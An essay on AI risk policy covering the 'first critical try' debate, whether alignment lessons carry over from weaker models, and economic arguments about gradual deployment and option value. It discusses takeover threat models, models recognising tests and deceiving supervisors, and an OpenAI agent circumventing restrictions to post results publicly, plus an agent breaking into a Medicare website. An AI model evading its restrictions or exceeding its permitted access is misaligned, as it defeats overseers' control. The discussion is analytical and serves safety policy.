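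Yudkowsky argues that using AIs to check each other does not remove the critical try, because if the whole arrangement fails, everyone dies and nobody can try another. Strictly speaking he is right, but Carlsmith's approach could still reduce the risk a great deal. If a takeover required twenty AIs instead of one, all twenty would have to go wrong within the same period. The risk falls less if the AIs were trained similarly and share the same faults.

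### How much carries over from weaker AI

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from that to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, wrote at about the same time that using the phrase "first critical try" downplays how much trial and error matters when less is at stake.

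In his 2026 post, Yudkowsky denies that he ever meant this and accuses his critics of misrepresenting a simple point because they cannot answer it. Under the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, listed the remarks by Christiano and Marks as examples of the misreading. In the argument that followed, Habryka held that having only one try makes trial and error insufficient, but not unimportant. NASA's job, for example, would not get any easier if it stopped running experiments. Another commenter imagined Bob accusing Alice of downplaying the importance of selling paintings, when she had only asked whether they would sell enough to pay the rent.

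Habryka and the other commenter are right about the logic, but that leaves open how much learning would be enough and how much developers are likely to get. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to use potentially untrustworthy AI safely, replied that the disagreement must be about quantities. He did not think the post contained arguments that could settle them.

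The dispute is about *transfer*, or how far lessons from weaker AI systems or smaller deployments hold for stronger or larger ones. Christiano expects a good deal of it, mainly because he expects AI's intelligence to increase gradually. Developers can then keep training AI as it improves, so they never have to rely on one method to work all the way from weak systems to very strong ones. He also thinks they can study deception before it becomes dangerous. They may never see the later problems if they fail to solve deception, but solving it would let them study those problems too. And he expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it can overpower people.

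These are good reasons to think that ability will grow gradually, but an AI's opportunities might not. Suppose a bank employee gets slightly more responsibility every year and has always been honest. One year the new responsibility is holding the only key to the vault. The employee has hardly changed, but stealing is now possible, and the earlier record is weaker evidence of honesty than it seemed. An AI's chance of winning might similarly go from negligible to good after a fairly small increase in ability. But an AI that overestimated its chances might try too soon, which would give people a warning.

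Christiano is more pessimistic about institutions than about the science. He expects companies to be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late. Error correction would then fail at its fourth step, the decision.

When Habryka's list revived his old comment, Marks explained that he now thinks each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. In his view, people can change that probability substantially by preparing with weaker AI, such as by doing safety research on it, having it do useful research, and making the world harder to attack. This continues until there is a catastrophe or people can hand over to AI that will manage the later levels properly.

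In symbols, if r₁, r₂ and so on are the risks at successive levels, the chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

If each of five levels carries a 10% risk, the total risk is about 41%. If preparation halves the risk at every level, the total falls to about 23%. Marks gives no such numbers, but the example illustrates his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thinks preparing with weaker AI would reduce the risk too little at the level where AI becomes lethal. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has not engaged with the best reasons for expecting such preparation to help, and that the 2026 post does not change this.

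Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the most useful attempt to reconcile the two sides by treating "first" as a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when nobody has ever reached space is very much a first try, while sending astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely is barely one. The ten safe flights alone would not justify much confidence in the capsule, because they show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The rest of the confidence comes from understanding how the capsule works.

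Kokotajlo puts the critical moment for AI towards that end of the scale. Developers usually combine many changes in each new model, and testing each change separately doesn't show how they will interact. The AI may recognise that it is in a test, which rockets can't do. Even a sincere AI might change its mind once it is running a research programme and debating with thousands of copies of itself.

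He also expects more than one critical try, since each generation of AI may help build the next and could get it wrong. He thinks people would have about a two-thirds chance of succeeding if the only difficulties were a single critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. With two independent tries, the chance of succeeding at both is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. After allowing for secrecy, competition between companies and how little anyone understands AI, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies go ahead with their present plans. He admits he has no good way to calculate this. His overall estimate of the chance of disaster is lower, because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

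Kokotajlo's scheme also suggests two kinds of remedy. Very realistic tests that the AI can't recognise as tests would make the real event less of a first try. Several layers of monitoring and backup would make it less critical, because one layer could fail without causing a catastrophe.

### What would count as evidence

Most of the existing evidence about transfer is researchers' judgement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published early in 2026, reported that some researchers had become more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that because progress has been smooth and new models are expensive to build, no single model will suddenly be able to take over, and developers can fail many times and still recover. Greenblatt said that basic methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than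 he expected.

The same people qualified their optimism. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that researchers were still working on "easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability. Models have become more capable since then, so these methods' record over the rest of 2026 is better evidence than the optimism at the start of the year.

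In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, gives a specific reason why transfer might fail. Supervisors can read a record of what a less capable AI did and judge whether it behaved badly, but they may not be able to tell when the AI is more capable than they are. Developers would then lose the information they had used both to train the AI and to check whether training had worked. A method with an excellent record on models people could check could therefore still fail on the first model they couldn't check.

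Researchers can imitate this situation safely by having a weak AI supervise a stronger one on tasks where the researchers, but not the supervisor, know the right answers. If the stronger AI learns to do the tasks properly, supervision can work even when the supervisor knows less. If it learns to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, that is evidence against the method carrying over to more capable AIs. Repeating the experiment with wider gaps in ability would show whether the method weakens gradually or suddenly.

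Each new model also provides a test. Before training it, a developer could write down which safeguards that worked on the last model should still work on this one, and then publish how many did. The developer could also try safeguards from three or four generations back to see how quickly they go out of date. A long run of correct predictions would support Marks and Christiano, particularly if it included models trained in new ways. If the predictions became less accurate as the gap between models grew, Yudkowsky's position would look stronger. A model that recognises the tests could spoil the results, so developers would also need to examine its internals.

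The order in which problems appear is informative too. Hubinger's team at Anthropic and others deliberately create misbehaving models, which they call model organisms, after the fruit flies and other convenient species that biologists study. If the problems found in strong models have usually turned up first in these weaker ones, developers are foreseeing them, which is one of the conditions Yudkowsky set for learning in the laboratory. If strong models keep showing problems that nobody had thought to look for, even stronger models will probably have more of them.

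Developers would still have to act on bad results. One commenter under the 2026 post hoped that tools for reading a model's internal workings would catch dangerous plans in time, turning a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replied that the company would continue anyway, fearing that a competitor would catch up. Kokotajlo reports that this happened in several of his group's war games, where the AIs warned that they could not reliably align the next generation and the players acting as CEOs overruled them.

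None of these experiments can include an AI that could take over, because the experiment would then be the critical try. They can show how well lessons from each generation of models have carried over to the next, and whether this is improving or getting worse. We can only extrapolate from there to a model that could take over, and how far we have to extrapolate depends partly on how much more powerful developers make each new model than the one before.

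## Moving in small steps when the effects are uncertain

If developers made each new AI model only slightly more powerful than the last, they would have less to extrapolate. Central bankers have a mathematical argument for small steps. Under the economist William Brainard's *attenuation principle*, a policymaker who is unsure of a policy's effect should use less of it than one who is sure. The argument covers only this kind of uncertainty. Jerome Powell put it as "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose". The Banque de France quotes Powell and traces the reasoning to a 1967 paper by Brainard.

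### Brainard's result

Suppose inflation is g points above target and a central bank can raise its interest rate by x points. Each point lowers inflation by an uncertain amount, with mean b and variance v. The bank wants to minimise the expected square of the gap that remains. It therefore minds overshooting as much as falling short, and a miss of two points is four times as bad as a miss of one. Its expected loss is

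(g − bx)² + vx².

The first term is the average miss, squared. The second is the spread around that average, which grows with x because every extra point of interest adds uncertainty. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to x is zero, which gives

x = gb / (b² + v).

If v is zero, x is g/b and the bank closes the gap exactly. The larger v is, the less the bank should do.

Suppose the gap is 2 points, and each point of interest lowers inflation by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. Then b is 1 and v is 0.25. A bank that ignored the uncertainty would raise its rate by 2 points, leaving inflation one point too high or one point too low, for an expected loss of 1.0. The formula gives an increase of 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6 points. That leaves inflation 1.2 points too high or 0.4 points too low, and the expected loss falls to 0.8.

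Doing slightly less helps because a small average miss becomes even smaller when squared. Cutting the rise from 2 to 1.9 creates an average miss of 0.1, which adds only 0.01 when squared, and reduces the second term by about 0.1. Each further cut of the same size adds more to the squared miss and takes less off the second term, until at 1.6 further cuts are no longer worthwhile.

The size of the best response depends on the ratio of the mean effect to its standard deviation. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, calculates that a ratio of 2, as in this example, calls for 80% of the full response, and a ratio of 1 for half of it. Critics at the time cited forecasts that the Fed would miss its targets as evidence that it was doing too little. Williams, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, replied that such forecasts don't prove a policy wrong. The bank in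 the example is right to choose a response that it expects to leave inflation 0.4 points too high.

The principle applies only to uncertainty about the instrument's effect. If oil prices might push inflation up or down regardless of what the bank does, that uncertainty adds a constant to the expected loss and doesn't change the best x. So uncertainty about where the economy is heading is not, by itself, a reason to do less.

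A cautious bank can also move again. If the effect of each move varies independently and the bank sees the remaining gap before its next move, each move cuts the expected squared gap by 80%, from 4 to 0.8, then 0.16, then 0.03.

Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice chair, popularized the principle among central bankers. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), his advice was to work out the right response ignoring uncertainty "and then do less", though he admitted that the result was not robust. Jefferson finds the same logic in how Alan Greenspan ran the Fed in the late 1990s. Greenspan suspected that new technology would let the economy grow quickly without inflation, and he kept persuading colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising rates. Inflation fell below 2% in 1997 and 1998, and the economy added 9.3 million jobs between 1996 and 1998.

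### What a cliff does to the calculation

Now suppose people stop believing in the target if inflation stays more than 1.1 points above it, and that this adds 10 to the loss. The bank's previous choice, 1.6, is now bad because half the time it leaves inflation 1.2 points above target.

| Rate rise | Gap left if the effect is weak | Gap left if it is strong | Expected loss | Expected loss with the cliff |
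|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.80 | 5.80 |
| 1.8 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best rise is now 1.8, just enough to stay off the cliff if the effect turns out weak. Brainard's case for caution depended on losses growing smoothly, so that a slightly larger shortfall did only slightly more harm, but near a cliff it can do much more.

A cliff on the other side has the opposite effect. If the penalty applies when the bank overshoots by more than 0.3 points, the best rise drops to about 1.53, lower than Brainard's answer. A policymaker has to know which side the cliff is on to tell whether it is a reason to do more or less.

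Small steps can be risky when interest rates are near their floor, because central banks have little room left to cut. Jefferson concludes from the 2008 financial crisis that promising to do "whatever it takes" is likely to work better in a crisis than promising cautious steps.

### Two objections from economists

Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) accept Brainard's principle as good advice for policymaking in general. But they argue in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* that inflation depends partly on what people expect the central bank to do, so a bank with a reputation for caution can make its own problem worse.

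In the earlier example, the cautious bank leaves on average a fifth of any gap, or 0.4 points out of 2. Firms that foresee this raise their prices by an extra 0.4 points, so the gap becomes 2.4. The bank then raises its rate by 1.92 and leaves 0.48, which firms also foresee. The process settles at a gap of 2.5 and a rate rise of 2. A bank that ignored uncertainty would raise its rate by the same amount, but the cautious bank has inflation averaging half a point above target and an expected loss of 1.25, compared with 1.0 for the other bank.

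This assumes that firms see the problem coming and adjust their prices fully. If they take time to work out what is happening, the bank can be cautious at first but must eventually raise its rate just as far. The Banque de France points out that the model is too simplified to show how much harm the mistake does. Dupraz and colleagues suggest that the bank should limit its own discretion, or that society should appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. Similarly, if companies expect an AI regulator to do less than it thinks necessary, they may plan riskier products, leaving the regulator with a bigger problem.

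The other objection comes from Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002), which shows that a central bank unsure how long inflation lasts may do better to act more strongly, because lower inflation now means less uncertainty about inflation later.

Uncertainty about how much inflation will persist can justify a larger rate rise. Suppose the bank knows exactly what its rate rise will do, but any excess inflation it leaves this year may carry over into the next. If half of the excess is certain to carry over, next year's squared gap between inflation and its target will be a quarter of this year's. If there is an even chance that all or none of it will carry over, the average is still half, but the expected squared gap is now half of this year's. Leftover inflation then does more expected harm, so it is worth removing more of it. If the starting gap is 2, and a rate rise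 of x lowers inflation by x but causes a loss of x² through lower output, the best rate rise goes up from 1.11 to 1.2.

*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this result back to 1979 and lists several later models that confirm it. Jefferson adds that rules designed for the worst case also tend to favour stronger action here. The same reasoning would apply to an AI failure that might spread by itself. If nobody knows whether the failure will die out or keep growing, containing it early is worth more than its average growth would suggest.

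### Which action should be smaller?

To use Brainard's formula, someone must first choose the instrument, x. If x is the amount of new AI capability that companies release, the formula implies releasing less when the effects are uncertain, but if x is regulation, it implies regulating more lightly when the effects of the rules are uncertain.

People act on both readings, though not necessarily because of Brainard. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a sequel to a September essay calling for slower AI development. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly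 to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Governor Newsom, by contrast, treated regulation as the action that needed evidence when he vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024.

In 2025 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would act on a concern, with a default of "otherwise, just keep shipping" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Disagreements like this about who bears the burden of proof are largely about which action to take in smaller steps when the effects are uncertain.

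Uncertainty about AI's dangers is not in itself a reason to regulate it lightly, though people often argue that it is. The mathematics favours smaller steps when we are unsure what our own actions will do. For a regulator, uncertainty about the dangers is mostly uncertainty about the situation, like a central bank's uncertainty about the oil price. Regulators may also be quite unsure what their rules would do, and that is a reason for lighter rules. For a company deciding how much capability to release, uncertainty about the dangers is uncertainty about the effects of the release, so it is a reason to release less.

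Even that doubt is a weaker reason for caution if the rules work best where the danger is greatest. Suppose the gap is 1 and the effect 0.5, or the gap is 3 and the effect 1.5, with equal probability. The averages are the same as before, but a step of 2 now closes the gap exactly in both cases, so there is no reason to take a smaller one. Dupraz and colleagues note that Brainard's original paper included some situations in which uncertainty calls for more action.

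People disagree about which AI policies risk disaster, so that risk alone can't settle which direction is safer. Someone who fears losing control of AI sees the danger in too much capability or too little protection, and so wants slower development and stronger rules. Someone whose worst fear is that a hostile country will build powerful AI first sees the danger in developing too slowly or regulating too much.

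Another result from Williams may be more useful for AI policy because it compares two instruments with each other instead of with doing nothing. A central bank can stimulate the economy by cutting its interest rate or by buying bonds, but it knows less about the effects of buying bonds. Williams finds that it should rely on the interest rate and buy bonds only when the rate can't go any lower. Similarly, if a well-understood safeguard and an untested one would give the same protection, a government should start with the well-understood one.

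But Williams assumes that both instruments work through the same channel. Combining them is better if they fail for unrelated reasons. With two independent instruments like the one in the example, a bank would use 0.89 of each, and its expected loss would fall from 0.8 to 0.44. It would also do more in total, 1.78 instead of 1.6. So uncertainty about each safeguard can be a reason to use several, provided they don't share a weakness.

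### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

AI companies already release models in steps. *Staged release* means giving one model to a small group, checking the results, and then letting more people use it. *Iterative deployment* means releasing a series of models and using lessons from each to make the next one safer.

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of iterative deployment. It used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one about the next. If progress is continuous, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

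In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the case for releasing models in steps. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) argues that society needs time to "contend with each successive level of AI capability". He promises caution while effects are uncertain and looser constraints as evidence comes in. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI does not intend releasing models in steps to be its only safety strategy. Altman still defended the approach at a conference in November, after that summer's agent incidents, saying that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe (凤凰网, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, 2026).

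OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small step that worked. Some OpenAI staff had been using a model that could work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. It was told to post some results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

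However, limiting who can use an agent does not limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cite it. That did no harm, but the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website was also internal, so delaying a public release would not have prevented the break-in.

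OpenAI's favourite lesson comes from GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It withheld the full model at first for fear of misuse, released a partial version, and published the rest months later. Altman now calls the fear misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The company's earlier account attributed its caution to the old belief in a sudden jump. Brundage, who worked on the release, replied that this belief had played no part and that OpenAI had released the model incrementally, sharing lessons at each step. Brundage's argument is stronger, because nobody could be sure beforehand that GPT-2 would prove harmless, as it did, and releasing it in stages was a sensible way to find out.

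Other critics doubt the steps are small enough. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. OpenAI itself treats lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has fixed it.

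In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if companies use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He expects some models to bring abrupt changes that make old precautions ineffective, perhaps just as failures become more dangerous. He also points out that a release affects more than its users. ChatGPT set off a rush of spending on AI that OpenAI could not have reversed by withdrawing the product.

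OpenAI has since moved some way towards this position. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Altman adding that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty.

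OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Every developer would then use the same measure, but a small improvement in perplexity could still bring a large increase in danger if it gave a model a risky new ability. OpenAI seems to allow for this, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

### When small steps teach anything

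Small steps are a way of learning only if each one is informative, shows its results soon enough, and is survivable.

A step can be too small to be informative. In Brainard's example, a rate rise of 1.6 points lowers inflation by either 0.8 or 2.4 points. If other influences typically move inflation by half a point, the central bank can usually tell which effect it is seeing. A rise of 0.1 lowers inflation by 0.05 or 0.15, a difference too small to detect among those other influences. The bank would need 256 separate changes of that size to estimate the effect as precisely as it could from one change of 1.6.

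So policymakers can learn more from larger steps, but Brainard's principle favours smaller ones. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* combines both considerations in one model and finds that the best policy is usually still more gradual than one that ignores the uncertainty. AI developers face the same trade-off, since a change as large as ChatGPT's sudden turn to flattery in 2025 is easier to spot than a gradual one.

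The results of each step also have to arrive before the next few steps. If a company takes ten steps of 0.2 before it has evidence about the first, it has in effect taken one step of 2. Central banks wait for results less than their reputation suggests. Havránek and Rusnák found an average lag of 29 months, so a committee that meets every six weeks makes about 20 more decisions before the first has its full effect on prices. The committee can work this way partly because the economy survives its mistakes.

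AI developers have less time between steps than they might like. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits three months for evidence may therefore lose its lead. This is a reason for rules that make everyone wait, which is roughly what OpenAI and Amodei now want.

Whether a mistake would be survivable is the hardest condition to check in advance. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He argues that slowing to 50 is not enough and that the driver has to stop. Amodei's latest offer was for Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future ones, which Häggström likens to slowing to 85.

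Slowing down is enough only if there are signs of danger before the edge. Suppose the signs begin at a distance w from the edge. A developer who moves in steps no longer than w will always stop at least once where the signs are visible before going over. With steps twice that long, the chance of stopping there is one half. If there are no signs, smaller steps only delay reaching the edge.

Häggström's fog analogy assumes that w is close to zero. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt this, at least for an AI that isn't hiding its intentions. Even if he is right, moving slowly could help if researchers used the time to find better ways to see the edge. But a 14-day wait is long enough only if Anthropic can find a dangerous flaw in that time, and OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the Medicare break-in.

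## Acting now or waiting to learn

The evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI too early and waiting too long for proof, is harder because laws are slow to make. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A rule can go out of date in that time. For example, some governments base the precautions a developer must take on how much computing power it used to train its model. Developers have since improved their models by letting them use more computing power when they answer, which a rule based on training does not count.

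Economists worked out much of the logic of acting or waiting in the 1970s, for decisions about land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

A government that floods a valley to build a dam can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that this difference is a reason to wait when people may learn more in the meantime. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. *Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" because other economists already used "option value" for something else.

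Suppose a technology yields 10 a period if it is safe and loses 30 a period if it is harmful, and there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. On average it yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 a period. There are two periods, and people can deploy the technology in the first or wait for the second. The better choice depends on whether they can withdraw it and on how they find out whether it is harmful.

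| Can people withdraw it? | What reveals the truth by the second period? | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Time, with or without use | 10 | 8 |
| No | Time, with or without use | 4 | 8 |
| No | Only use | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, deploying now yields an average of 2 in the first period. People then keep the technology if it is safe, which adds 0.8 × 10, or 8, and withdraw it if it isn't. Waiting yields the same 8 in the second period but nothing in the first. So there is no reason to delay a technology that is worth having on average and that people can withdraw.

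In the second row, waiting still yields 8, but deploying yields an average of 2 in each period because the news that the technology is harmful comes too late to act on.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, gave investors a rule for such cases in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). Under this rule, they should go ahead only when they would lose more by deferring a project than they expect to gain from what they learn by waiting. In the example, people who defer lose the 2 that the technology would have yielded in the first period. The information is worth 6, because people who wait and learn nothing would deploy anyway and expect 2, while people who learn the truth expect 8.

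That 6 is the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe it in *Quasi-Option Value* as a tax that would correct the decision of someone who ignored the chance to learn. That person would deploy now, because deploying now yields 4 and deploying later yields 2. Subtracting the tax of 6 from the 4 leaves −2, so waiting is better by 4, which is the correct margin.

Arrow and Fisher allowed for some irreversible actions. In the example, if the chance of harm were below one in seven, deploying immediately would be best, even with no way back. Somebody who ignored the possibility of learning more would deploy at any chance below one in four, so option value changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between one in seven and one in four.

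More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the technology yielded 20 when safe and lost 70 when harmful, its average would still be 2 a period, and deploying it irreversibly would still be worth 4. But waiting would be worth 16 instead of 8, because people who wait get the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how firms adopt AI, finds the same pattern and adds that uncertainty makes small trials more valuable too.

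Option value is a different reason for caution from Brainard's rule, under which a central bank should do less when it is unsure how strongly its instrument will affect the economy. Brainard's rule applies even if the bank never learns anything more, but waiting has option value only if someone will learn something before the next decision.

### Evidence that comes only from use

In the table's third row, people who wait have learned nothing by the second period. They deploy anyway, with an expected payoff of 2. Deploying now is worth 4, so they only lose a period of use by waiting.

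Fisher and Hanemann use offshore oil as an example of *learning by doing*, where the evidence comes only from going ahead. An oil company can't be sure how much oil lies off the California coast until it drills. Their example of *learning by waiting* is research into whether wild plants have medical uses. Biologists can study the plants without anyone building on the land where they grow, so the evidence can arrive whether or not building goes ahead, although someone has to pay for the research. Fisher and Hanemann thought that people usually learn about environmental harms by waiting.

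Whether to act now or wait to learn about AI depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but it is much harder to find out that way what ten years of using chatbots does to children.

If people can learn whether the technology is safe only by using it, they can run a pilot. Suppose they deploy it at one-tenth scale and can't withdraw it. The pilot yields 0.2 on average in the first period. If the technology proves safe, they expand it to full scale, which adds 8 on average. If it proves harmful, they keep bearing a tenth of the full-scale loss. With a 0.2 chance of losing 3, this subtracts 0.6 on average. The total is 7.6, close to the 8 they would get if they could learn the answer just by waiting.

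This works only if the pilot reveals what the technology would do at full scale, which for AI is the disputed question of transfer. If the pilot has a chance q of exposing a harmful technology, it is worth

2.2 + 5.4q.

Deploying at full scale immediately is worth 4, so the pilot is better only if q is greater than one in three. A pilot that people wrongly believe is informative is worth 2.2 and also gives them false confidence.

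The economist A. Myrick Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right policy depends on how much development it takes to get the information. For any proposed AI pilot, the main thing to find out is still how large it must be to provide the information needed.

### Slow adoption while time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the reasoning of the second row to a whole economy. In the paper's model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as cyberattacks or disinformation. If it does, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage they do.

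Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but every quiet year makes one less likely. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, then in quiet years μ falls at a rate of

λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability, μ, that there will be a disaster, and suppose that if there is one, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

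The best policy is to let the industries that could do the least damage adopt the new technology first, and let the others follow as the danger decreases. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Its potential for damage also grows faster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

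Without regulation, companies would switch to the new technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. The wrong industries might also switch first, since a social media company could profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a separate tax on the technology's use in each industry. If that is impractical, a government could ban its use until a set date in the industries where it is most dangerous.

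The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so an early delay gives up almost no benefit. In the slower case, the new technology is only about 6% better after ten years, and under their formula no industry switches to it for the first 18. In some industries AI is already a much bigger improvement than that, so waiting gives up more than they assume.

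A more basic problem is that people in the model learn at the same speed whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mainly for simplicity, and they accept that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk.

### Faster adoption in order to learn

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using AI. The model has two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses for which people have adopted AI, so only full adoption is certain to reveal it.

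If people can withdraw AI, learning by doing favours faster adoption. It can even justify adopting a technology that loses money on average. Suppose the chance of harm in the two-period example is 30% instead of 20%. The technology then loses an average of 2 a period, so somebody who couldn't learn would reject it. But deploying it shows whether it is harmful, and people can withdraw it if it is. On average, they lose 2 in the first period and gain 0.7 × 10, or 7, in the second. Deploying stays worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches 40%.

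When people can't withdraw AI, being able to learn makes optimists deploy it more slowly and mild pessimists deploy it sooner. With a 20% chance of harm and no way to learn, people would deploy at full scale. If they can learn in the way Gans assumes, the best scale for the first period is two-thirds, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for deploying fully. At a 26% chance of harm, people who couldn't learn would not deploy at all, but those who can learn do best by starting at a little under half scale.

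Here the one-tenth pilot has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm, so it is worth 2.7 instead of 7.6. Whether a small trial is prudent or nearly useless therefore depends on how likely it is assumed to be to expose harm, an assumption that both sides in a debate may have left unstated.

Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for many products, such as drugs, but they work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a product. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still have broad effects once everyone uses it. The 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users fits Gans's model well, because OpenAI's tests missed the problem, users revealed it within days, and OpenAI could restore the old version.

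However, the model overstates how much people learn from use. Americans have been eating more linoleic acid for decades, and nutritionists still disagree about its effects. Wide use exposes more people to a possible harm and leaves researchers fewer non-users to compare them with. A government that speeds up adoption to learn from it should first make sure somebody is measuring the effects, and should probably hold the technology back in some places.

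### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore models a company that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. The company decides at each date how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. A regulator learns too, but never more than the company does. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

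The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were in charge, given what it knows by then, and caps the company at that level. The cap rises if the evidence is reassuring and otherwise stays where it is. In the two-period example, if people learn in the way Gans assumes, the cap would be two-thirds of full scale in the first period. In the second, it would rise to full scale if no harm had appeared and otherwise stay at two-thirds.

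Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. The policy works even though the regulator never finds out what the company knows, because a company that is too eager to proceed will hold back only when it has a good reason. Suppose society loses 30 from a harmful technology but the company bears only 10 of that, and both gain 10 from a safe one. Considering a single period, society would want to stop if the chance of harm were above 25%, while the company would want to stop only if it were above 50%. So whenever the company wants to stop, society would want it to stop too.

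Among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Under some other policies, the company could change its behaviour to win easier rules.

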